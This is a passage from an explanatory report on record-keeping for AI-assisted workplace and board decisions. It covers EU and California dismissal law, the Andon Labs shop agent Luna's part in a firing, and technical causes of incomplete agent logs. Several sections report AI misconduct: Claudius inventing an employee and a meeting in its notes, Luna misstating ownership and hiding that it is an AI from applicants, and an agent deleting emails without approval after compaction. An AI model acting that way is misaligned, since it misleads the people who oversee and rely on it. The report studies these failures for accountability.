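The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with decisions much closer to dismissal in its judgments of 4 April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain the automated decisions to the drivers. The court also required Uber to explain how it allocated rides and set fares, and Ola to explain how it used scores such as a driver's estimated probability of fraud. The drivers were entitled to know the main criteria and their role in the decisions.

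The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that organise work through an app or website. A human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The company must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must answer any request for a review within two weeks. These rights also apply when software only supported the decision, so a worker need not prove that the human's role was a formality. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and until a country does so, its platform workers depend mainly on the GDPR. The directive does not cover employees of an ordinary shop or office.

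### California's law on automated dismissals

On 30 September 2026 the governor of California signed the No Robo Bosses Act. He had vetoed its predecessor a year earlier (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026). In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney called it the first such law in the United States. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

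An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. That term includes AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, so it would cover an agent that recommends dismissals. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a human reviewer must corroborate the result, using the system's data or other material such as personnel files, work samples or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

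The employer must then give the employee a separate notice in plain language, stating that it relied primarily on such a system and that a human corroborated the output, and naming a contact. If she asks, the employer must also give her a meaningful description of her own data that the system used. The notice need not give the reason for the dismissal. Nor must the employer explain how the system turned her data into a recommendation, so a worker in Sacramento is less protected on this point than one in Vienna.

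The law's weak point is that it does not define "primarily". An employer that believes its manager relied mainly on her own judgement will send no notice, and the employee may never learn that a system was involved. If the case does reach court or the Labor Commissioner, and somebody shows that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That will be difficult without a record of the human review. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but a claimant can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. A collective agreement can waive the law if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

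Discrimination law is another reason to keep records. Diez's *From Hire to Fire* describes how iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle a claim that its software had automatically rejected older applicants. It also notes that California extended its record-keeping rules in 2025. Employers there must now keep data from automated employment decisions for four years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months.

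### What directors must show about strategy

Under company law, courts mostly leave the merits of a strategy to the directors and examine how they reached the decision. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the business judgment rule presumes that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. The directors of Trans Union lost this protection in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). They had approved the sale of the company in a meeting of about two hours, after a twenty-minute oral presentation and without reading the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves, even though the price was well above the market price of the shares.

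A board that approved an agent's proposal after reading a one-page summary would run a similar risk. Delaware law does protect directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. An AI agent is none of these, but a finance director is an officer, so the protection covers a board that relies on her report, even if the report is an agent's analysis that she has checked and presented as her own. Directors also face less financial risk than the Trans Union case suggests, because Delaware has since allowed companies to exempt them from damages for carelessness, and most large companies do.

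British directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence under the Companies Act 2006. They may delegate work but must supervise it. The company must keep minutes of directors' meetings for ten years. German law protects a director from liability if she could reasonably believe, on the basis of adequate information, that she was acting for the company's benefit. It is stricter about proof, because in a dispute she has to prove that she took proper care. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has also held that directors who rely on outside legal advice must check whether it is plausible. If courts applied the same standard to an agent's advice, a director would need to understand at least its main figures and assumptions, and would be wise to keep a record of them.

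None of the three legal systems lets a machine take over these duties. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. German law requires the same of members of a stock corporation's management and supervisory boards, who must also have full legal capacity. Britain still permits one company to be a director of another, provided that at least one director is a human. An AI agent is neither a human nor a company, so it cannot be a director there either. A company in any of these places therefore could not give an AI system a board vote like the one SKAI has in Kazakhstan, but it could invite one as an observer, as International Holding Company did with Aiden Insight. The human directors would still be answerable for how they used its advice.

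### A dismissal and a shop closure

Suppose the till in the Monday example, which entered some receipts twice, also counted each duplicate as a mistake by the cashier. An agent calculates her error rate, gives her a low score and recommends dismissal, and a manager signs. "Too many till errors" would be a true account of the agent's reason, but the cashier could not contest it properly without seeing the receipts. In California, the manager would have to compare the score with the till data or other evidence, and would have a fair chance of noticing the duplicates. The GDPR would entitle the cashier to her own data and, if the manager's signature was a formality, to an explanation of how the agent had used it.

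Suppose the agent recommends closing a shop with 25 employees, and the board agrees. The decision to close falls under company law. But if all 25 lose their jobs within a month, EU law on collective redundancies requires the employer to consult their representatives and to tell them in writing the reasons, the numbers and the criteria for selecting people. If the company uses the agent to choose which five employees may move to another branch, the rules for decisions about people apply to that choice.

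Few of these laws name a particular document. The table lists what the organisation would need in its files to prove that it had complied.

| | Dismissing the cashier | Closing the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Her personal data as the system used them, including the receipts counted as errors | The sales figures and forecasts that the directors received |
| The system's part | Logs for at least six months (EU, from December 2027); the procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | No specific duty, though a German director might need the agent's analysis to prove that she took care |
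| The human's part | Who oversaw the system, with what training and authority (EU); what the reviewer used to corroborate the score (California) | Minutes of the meeting, and any questions the directors asked about the proposal |
| Reasons | The main elements of the decision (EU); in California, only that a system was used and a human confirmed its output | Reasons for the redundancies and criteria for selection (EU) |
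| Who can see them | The cashier, the authorities and the courts | Staff representatives for the redundancies; shareholders to a limited extent |

In Delaware, shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect board minutes and the materials the board received for a decision. Shareholders will usually have trouble obtaining an agent's working files if those files never reached the board. A company that wants to keep an agent's analysis from its shareholders therefore has some incentive to show the directors less of it, although directors who see too little may fail in their duty to inform themselves.

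### Trade secrets and cost

Companies have reasonable grounds for wanting to limit disclosure. A credit agency may have spent years developing a formula that competitors could copy if it were disclosed. Drivers who know how software detects fraud can learn to avoid detection. Explaining one person's score may also reveal data about others, since a cashier's error rate means little unless it is compared with her colleagues' rates. A small shop may be unable to afford to store every input and have someone explain it on request.

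The Court of Justice of the European Union accepts that trade secrets and other people's data deserve protection, and it does not require companies to hand over their full algorithm. But a company cannot decide alone what to withhold. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and determines how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Judges in Amsterdam had reached a similar result in 2023, when they found that secrecy did not justify leaving drivers without an explanation of decisions that put them out of work.

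Trade secrecy can limit who sees a record, but a company with no record cannot use this procedure because it has nothing to give the authority. Legislators have made more allowance for cost than judges have. The Omnibus delayed the duties and gave somewhat larger firms several concessions that small ones already had, whereas the Court of Justice refused to accept complexity as an excuse for a missing explanation.

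The procedure is slow, however. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough. The enforcing authority in Vienna then decided that the agency had done its duty, although it had given her no further information, and she had to sue again. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling, and sent the case back to Vienna. If the agency had kept its logs for only six months, they would have been deleted years before the Court of Justice ruled.

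## What do the records of an AI shop manager show?

Andon Market is a small shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, prints and games. Its manager is Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. The startup Andon Labs leased the premises, gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop opened on 1 April 2026. In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), conversation logs show that Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy and let the problem continue for months. Luna recommended the dismissal only after the lab's staff prompted it.

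Luna does most of a shop manager's office work. It handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). It works through email, a phone line, security cameras and a credit card. Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. It also runs software that checks Luna's behaviour against its standing instructions and alerts people to any breach.

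### The dismissal in order

Luna wrote an employee handbook. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), its attendance policy said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna wrote the handbook six days before the hiring, according to a summary of an article from The Decoder on the Japanese site TechFeed.

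The worker then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. TechFeed reports that Luna recorded only six of the 17. By then it had lost track of the handbook, since an agent's stored notes affect a decision only if something brings them back into its context window. Even the six recorded occasions would have called for a written warning if three were unexcused and fell within 30 days.

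Eventually staff at the lab told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna found the handbook but did not immediately recommend dismissal. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* say it first proposed a formal warning, while TechFeed says the warning was verbal.

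Accounts differ on what changed the recommendation. According to Scottish Legal News and TechFeed, staff told Luna that the worker had already received warnings. IBTimes UK says they asked it to think harder about whether the worker suited the job. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) claims that a manager made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome, but that newsletter appears to be machine-written, and the other accounts do not support its claim. Most of the reports retell interviews with the lab or its own post of 14 August, so they are not independent evidence.

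Luna then recommended "parting ways", citing the lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. TechFeed mentions that the worker had bought snacks on the company card and left the shop floor without permission. Luna also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. The lab's staff reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) explains that a human had to do it because Luna had advised doing it in a conversation. The dismissal probably happened in July or earlier, since LobsterBlog dates it to July and News Anyway describes a July incident as coming after it.

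### The missing warnings

The remark about earlier warnings may have decided the outcome. If Scottish Legal News and TechFeed report the order correctly, Luna proposed a warning before the remark and dismissal after it. It therefore matters whether the worker had received any earlier warnings.

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* says that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. But TechFeed, citing an earlier post by the lab, says that Luna and Mona, the agent that runs the lab's café in Stockholm, had responded to 27 unexcused late arrivals without issuing any warnings. The two statements may cover different periods, or the lab's staff may have given the warnings. An outsider cannot tell who gave them, when, or whether the worker received them in writing. Without the warnings, a reader cannot tell whether the worker had a fair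 chance to improve.

The word "unexcused" in the policy causes a similar problem. Luna routinely forgave lateness, so a worker could reasonably think it had been excused. News Anyway reports that in July an employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged it as "no issue". A count of late arrivals based on Luna's log would miss that morning. The count of 17 must therefore have come from something other than Luna's six entries, perhaps the cameras or the messages, but the reports do not give its source.

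The handbook may also have changed in the meantime. Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna revised it after camera footage showed an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour. A full record would need to include the version that applied on each late shift.

### Who made the decision?

Many headlines said that an AI had fired a worker. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, makes the same claim in an AI-generated summary that omits the prompts and the human review. The entry's full title adds that the dismissal led to financial losses. The shop was losing money, but none of the other accounts attributes the losses to the dismissal.

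AbouBenAdhem, a commenter on a discussion forum, took the opposite view, that Luna had not managed anyone and had merely agreed with the human who prompted it. That goes a little too far, because Luna's first answer was a warning, although staff had already hinted that the worker might not fit. Luna also gave reasons and a milder alternative. But the lab's staff chose when to raise the issue, told Luna where to look, apparently supplied the fact that changed its answer, and approved the result. If they had said nothing, the worker would probably have kept the job for some time, because Luna had let months of lateness pass.

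Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, told Business Insider, which News Anyway quotes, that his staff would stop Luna from doing anything illegal or unethical, but that this dismissal was warranted. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports this as a rule that the lab intervenes only in such cases. But its staff had already intervened by raising the question. They then reviewed the answer themselves, so the person who approved the dismissal may have been the one who first suggested that the worker did not fit. In its launch post, which Fortune (2026) quotes, the lab promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." The lab kept that promise, but it has not published anything that shows how thorough the review was.

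The table compares what is public with what somebody contesting the dismissal would need.

| Stage | What the lab and the press have reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts, six of them in Luna's log | The rota, the actual arrival times and the source of the count |
| Checking | Staff apparently told Luna about earlier warnings | The warnings, and the worker's own account |
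| Analysing | Lateness, spending, ignored instructions, unreliability | How much each counted, and whether lateness alone would have been enough |
| Forming options | Dismissal, or a final warning with a two-week plan | Whether anyone considered a later start or fewer shifts |
| Choosing | Luna recommended dismissal | Why the two-week plan lost |
| Approving | Staff at the lab reviewed the recommendation | Who they were, what they read and whether anyone disagreed |
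| Acting | Humans carried out the dismissal | The date, and the reasons the worker received |
| Reviewing | The lab replayed the case with other models | Whether the shop then opened on time more often |

Andon Labs may hold most of this, and it has a good reason not to publish a former employee's file. But it could release a redacted timeline with the exact words its staff used, which matter more than the worker's name.

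### Seven models on the same case

The lab also reran the recorded decision. According to TechFeed, it gave the scenario to seven language models three times each. Four models recommended dismissal every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and the lab gave no reason for the difference. After a user of the social network X predicted that the older GPT-4o would not fire the worker, the lab tested that model too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

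The lab's announcement, which Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* reproduces, says that "most models would have done the same". Four out of seven is a narrow majority, and three runs per model is very few. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time would do so in all three runs about half the time, so a perfect score does not show that a model is consistent.

GPT-4o mostly declined to dismiss the worker, although users had criticised the model for flattering them. This is some evidence against the view that a model simply agrees with whoever prompts it. TechFeed instead interprets the result as the leniency one would expect from a flattering model. Both interpretations are possible, because such a model could side with the manager who is asking or with the worker it has been chatting to.

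The replays mainly test whether the choice of model affected the decision. They reveal little about the effect of the prompts if every model received the same ones. To find out whether the remark about earlier warnings caused the dismissal, the lab could replay the conversation without it, as in the cheaper-invoice test from the coffee example. This would require only the saved conversation and some computing time. The reports include no result from such a test.

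A replay also depends on knowing which model made the original decision. The lab says Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8, but The Next Web says it was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lab should know best, but its shop has changed models more than once. News Anyway reports that Luna was running Claude Fable 5 during the July incident. A photograph accompanying KQED's December 2026 podcast *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen. An investigator who asked the current Luna about the dismissal would therefore be questioning a different model from the one that recommended it.

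### A failed check in the next hiring

The search for a replacement is in some ways more revealing, because Luna checked the applicant and then disregarded the result. The applicant had changed jobs frequently, among other warning signs. TechFeed reports that the models still recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 replays, and that they treated the job changes as broad experience.

When the lab reminded the models what the dismissed worker had done, 18 of the 21 runs recommended checking references first. Luna then tried to contact the applicant's references but reached none of them. It still gave the applicant a paid trial shift, and afterwards it again recommended hiring the applicant. In the replays, 17 of 21 runs did the same. The lab finally required at least one confirmed reference. Nobody could confirm one, so the applicant did not get the job.

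Someone reading the entry "references checked" would not learn that Luna reached nobody and recommended hiring anyway. It also helps to decide the consequences of a check beforehand. In this case, Luna had nothing left to reinterpret once the lab had stated what would happen without a reference.

### When readers asked for the logs

In April, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, doubted that Luna was really running the shop. One asked for logs that separated human decisions from AI decisions. Luna answered in a post on Andon Market, *On Running a Real Business*, 13 days after the shop opened.

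The post says that transparency matters and that it will show what the logs look like, but it then gives a description written by Luna. Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when it meets an obstacle. Its examples are orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell art on commission, and changes to the staff schedule. It says no human approved any of these first. It also says it reported a broken checkout tool to the Board.

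All of this may be true, but readers cannot check it. A log entry for the seafood might give the supplier's offer, the quantity, the time of the order and the name of whoever first suggested stocking it. Such records almost certainly existed. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), on the lab's earlier vending machines, mentions more messages, reasoning and tool calls than people could check by hand, and describes other AI agents the lab used to monitor them. A few days of redacted entries would have answered the question much better than the post did.

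The post also counts a decision as Luna's own if no human approved it beforehand. This leaves out who started it. If a member of staff mentions that tinned seafood is selling well elsewhere and Luna then orders some, the order counts as Luna's decision, although it might never have happened without the suggestion. The dismissal would be even harder to classify, because humans raised the question, Luna made a recommendation and humans approved it. A log would need to name who started, shaped and approved each decision, because a single column for "human or AI" would be too crude.

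When asked whether it could fire people, Luna wrote in a post that it technically could, but would first work with an employee if performance became a problem. A few months later, it was letting most of one worker's late arrivals pass without comment. The post also says that no team of engineers is secretly controlling Luna, but the lab's staff later intervened at least once.

### What Luna has said about itself

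Luna's other statements about its position and conduct are not always reliable either. Andon Market's website describes the shop as AI-owned and signs a quotation "Luna, Owner". In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said that Andon Labs fully owns the shop, which is correct. Anyone asking who is responsible for the dismissal would get a different answer depending on which statement they read. LobsterBlog reports that Luna once offered to send an employee money through Venmo, although it had no Venmo account.

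Luna also did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. The Next Web quotes its explanation that mentioning this in the listing would confuse candidates and put off good ones. In this case the explanation fits what Luna did well, but it comes from the agent itself, and nobody has reported a test of it.

Another explanation is more doubtful. An employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car, and Luna agreed, which may have broken California's labour law. According to LobsterBlog, Luna later said, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." The model may never have considered the law, in which case this honest-sounding self-criticism would describe something that did not happen. The lab could learn more by adding the rule on rest days to Luna's instructions and repeating the request.

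For some decisions, there is no explanation to test. Success reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below a male employee's. No other report confirms this, and with so few employees, differences in experience or duties might explain the gap. If Luna kept no record of how it set each rate, the lab would have difficulty proving that they did.

### Claudius and the meeting that never took place

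Andon Labs had already run a shop with Anthropic in Project Vend, which began in 2025. An agent nicknamed Claudius sold snacks and other goods to staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It looked for suppliers, chose stock, set prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that a later version in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom gave away stock, including a PlayStation 5.

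Claudius also made things up about its own conduct. According to Anthropic's June 2025 account of the first phase, Claudius claimed to have discussed restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius insisted that it had signed the original contract in person, at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering goods. After staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius tried to alert Anthropic's security team.

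Claudius's notes are worse from an auditor's point of view, because they recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. In it, somebody had supposedly told Claudius that its belief in being human was an April Fool's joke. The entry was plausible and explained the odd behaviour of the day before, and the agent could draw on it in later decisions. An auditor who had only the notes might well have believed it, but an event log made by the surrounding software would have contained no matching message or call. An agent's own notes should therefore not be the only record of what it did.

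In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius got newer models and better tools, including a customer database, an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and links for collecting payments. Anthropic also required it to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request, because it had tended to reply immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Prices rose and promised waiting times grew, but both were more realistic. The business expanded to New York and London, revenue improved, and it had far fewer weeks with losses.

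The better records probably helped, since an agent that can see what it paid for a cube is less likely to sell it at a loss. But Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the procedures at the same time, and added a second agent as chief executive, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Some kinds of decision did not improve. When an employee proposed fixing a price for onions months in advance, both agents were in favour until a colleague mentioned that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958, a legal problem that an inventory system cannot catch. Anthropic still found Claudius naive about contracts, security and impersonation.

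### Evidence from interested parties

Anthropic and Andon Labs both have something to gain from these stories. Anthropic sells the models, and Andon Labs advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" in its profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator (*Andon Labs*). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup, and admits that his article helps to market it.

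Andon Labs announced the dismissal as the first by an AI boss, which is a story a company seeking attention would want. But it also disclosed that it had to remind Luna to act, which makes the story less impressive. Anthropic likewise had little commercial reason to make up the story about Sarah. Such admissions deserve more trust than the lab's general conclusions, and for some purposes one true case is enough. The Claudius case shows that an agent can record in its notes a meeting that never took place. Neither company has published enough of its logs for anyone else to count how often agents do this.

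Outsiders have confirmed parts of the story. An employee told Pirate Wires that the dismissal was real, that the former colleague had been unreliable, and that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" as a supervisor. The Next Web reports that two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs in June while Luna was offline. The attendant was not allowed to take their money, and the purchase took about two weeks of emails. These accounts support the lab's description of an agent that often fails to act, but neither visit gave access to the decision records.

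Petersson's most quoted conclusion is that a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, so he may well be right. But the lab gave the case to seven language models and, as far as has been reported, to no human managers. It could have tested the claim by giving a few dozen shop managers the same file, with and without the remark about earlier warnings.

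## Why do current agents not keep a complete record?

Everything an AI agent reads or writes passes through the ordinary software around its language model, and that software could save nearly all of it. When a record has gaps, it is usually because somebody chose not to save something or never thought to. Technical limits explain less, since they mainly restrict how much a model can consider at once and make it hard to get the same answer twice.

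### When the context window fills

When an agent's text nears the limit of its context window, the software usually asks a language model to summarise the work so far, then replaces the original text in the window with the summary. Programmers call this compaction. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). The timing is partly a design choice. *Slipstream* (2026) explains that many agents compact well before the window is full because models become less accurate as their input grows.

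In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured what the summaries leave out. They asked agents running on leading commercial models to rebuild two existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as staying off the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In conversations between real users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A summary of the coffee task would therefore probably keep "set the price" but might lose "ask before any change of more than 10%". Someone who read only that summary could conclude that the owner had never made the rule.

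The loss can also change what an agent does. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was told to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user agreed. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary. In the paper's wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Most of the models tested there were small and freely available, so the best commercial models may keep more.

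Keeping a separate list of the user's constraints, which the software adds back after every summary, raised the share to over 90%. The list helps the agent follow its instructions, but a complete record requires the software to save the full conversation to a file before removing it from the window. This takes little more than disk space. The software should also save the summary, because the model worked from it afterwards. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the summary alone, so a reader needs both texts.

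Some software also clears old tool results to save space and money. It keeps the name of the tool and the request, but replaces the result with a note that it has been cleared. If the log is a copy of the context window, a reader can see that the agent opened the supplier's invoice but not what price was on it.

### Notes, documents and web pages

Agents often overwrite their stored memory. If the coffee agent replaces the note "supplier charges $9 a kilo" with "supplier charges $10 a kilo", nobody can later tell which figure it used in March. Designers could prevent this by keeping every version with its date. Some designs, such as MemAgent, which Salle and colleagues mention, also limit the memory to a fixed length, so new material has to replace old. The record should also show which notes the software fetched for a decision, because a stored note may not have been used. Luna's attendance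 policy was still in its files while the agent was letting the lateness pass.

Many agents save only the address of a web page or the name of a file, which takes less space than a copy. But the content can change after the agent reads it. A competitor's web page may show one price at 09:02 and another at noon. Only a stored copy fully preserves what the agent read. If copyright or size rules that out, the software can save a hash, a short code calculated from the content. A reader can then detect that the page has changed, but cannot recover what it used to say.

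### Model updates and hidden reasoning

Most companies pay a provider for access to a language model over the internet rather than running one themselves. The provider can update the model, or its own standing instructions and filters, while the customer's software stays the same. For this reason, *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, calls re-running a prompt the next month "a new experiment."

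Providers withdraw old models partly to save money, because keeping them available ties up expensive computers. Customers can reduce this loss by requesting a dated version, if the provider offers one, and logging which version answered. Once the provider withdraws that version, however, they can no longer use it for a rerun. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers can keep it for as long as it likes, but it has to pay for the computers and may have to accept a weaker model.

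Providers also withhold information. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but some providers choose to show customers only a summary. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full text, which rivals could use to train their own models.

The hidden reasoning may contain information that appears nowhere else. When Salle and colleagues deleted the reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's average score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. The test used only three papers with two runs each, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A customer cannot recover reasoning that the provider never sent, but it can choose a model that shows the full text or negotiate for the provider to keep a copy for auditors. Even the full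 text may not accurately describe how the agent reached its decision.

### Conclusions from sub-agents

Suppose the coffee agent sends a sub-agent to search 40 suppliers' catalogues, and the sub-agent returns "no cheaper supplier found". The main agent's log contains only that reply, but the sub-agent's log might show that 25 of the catalogues failed to load.

Returning only the conclusion is a sensible design choice because it leaves room in the main agent's context window. The basis for the decision is lost only if the software deletes the sub-agent's conversation or stores it without a link to the decision. A shared case number in both agents' logs would provide that link. In a method called Context-Folding, a single agent does something similar by branching off to complete a sub-task and then replacing the steps with a summary. Salle and colleagues left the division of tasks among sub-agents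 to future research, so their figures don't show how much information is lost that way.

### Why a rerun can give a different answer

A company may get a different answer when it replays a decision, even if it has avoided all these losses and has the exact input and the same model.

A language model gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software normally picks among the high-scoring tokens with some randomness, so some variation is intentional. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same request should always get the same answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported 80 different answers when the model Qwen3-235B was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero.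 All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

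On a busy server, other customers' requests can affect the scores a request gets. The server processes requests in batches to use its chips more efficiently, and the programs on those chips divide up long sums differently for small and large batches. The same request can therefore get very slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. The same token usually still scores highest, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, the difference can reverse their order.

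Thinking Machines Lab found that the chips' parallel processors are not what makes a language model's results vary in ordinary use, since repeating the same multiplication with the same batch gave exactly the same result every time. Many programmers had blamed the processors because they may finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order.

Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then sent them again while the server was handling several at once. In most cases hundreds of tokens matched, but after the first difference the two answers soon had little in common. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the effect is especially strong in models that write long reasoning, and that changing the number or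 type of chips also alters answers.

The more steps an agent's task has, the less likely a rerun is to repeat them all. If each of 50 independent steps repeats with probability 0.98, the whole sequence repeats with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To raise that to 90%, each step would have to repeat about 99.8% of the time. Real steps are not independent, because an early change alters the input to everything that follows. But many changes are harmless. An agent may well set the same price whether it opens the invoice before or after the sales figures.

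An agent's software environment can make a replay differ from the original run even when no language model is involved. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the code that agents had written in 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. When they restored the declared settings, 42 runs passed their checks for a faithful replay. This rose to 68 when they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction. In one pair of replays, an identical request to an app returned an identical response but made different changes to the database, so a company that compared only the responses would have thought the replay had succeeded.

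### Methods for getting the same answer twice

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the programs on the chips so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The method slowed a test with a smaller model from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after an improvement. Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, soon added modes based on the same idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang mode.

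Gond and colleagues showed that one request for a repeatable answer can slow down all the others. When one of 11 simultaneous requests required it, the server had to use slower programs for all 11, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Their own method, LLM-42, generates text at normal speed, then recalculates the latest tokens in groups of a fixed size and goes back if any differ. This limits most of the slowdown to the requests that need a repeatable answer. *CoRun* (2026) instead fills up each batch to a fixed size while the model is generating text.

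Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long text into parts or reuse calculations from an earlier request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations of the special modes in vLLM and SGLang under these changes. Three passed every test with a Llama model, but all four failed some tests of every type with Google's small Gemma model. The tests compared scores down to the last bit, so many of the mismatches would not have changed any words in the output. Qin and colleagues then built a system with a mathematical proof of repeatability under stated assumptions. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

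All these methods require control of the server, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the original method also depends on keeping the same hardware and software. Someone who pays for access to a model usually controls none of these. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that some leading models may not accept a temperature setting. It also found that a model replayed exactly when it ran locally, handled one request at a time and used a fixed starting point for its random numbers. Commercial services therefore don't give repeatable answers largely because this saves money.

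An audit may not need a repeatable model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores each response from a model or tool with a hash of the request. During a replay, the software answers a matching request with the stored response instead of calling the model. This reliably reconstructs what happened, but it cannot show whether the model would give the same answer again. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a result can be traced without being repeated identically, as long as the organisation keeps a record of the starting inputs, the files and outside systems involved, the final check and the accepted result.

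### What monitoring tools record

Companies that run many agents often monitor them with software originally meant to help engineers find faults and control costs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for monitoring data so that tools from different vendors can read it. Its basic unit is a span, a timed entry for one operation, such as a call to a language model or a tool.

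The default settings leave out most of what an auditor would want. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, monitoring software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user switches this on. For the coffee price, the difference would look like this:

| Question | Default settings | With all content switched on |
|---|---|---|
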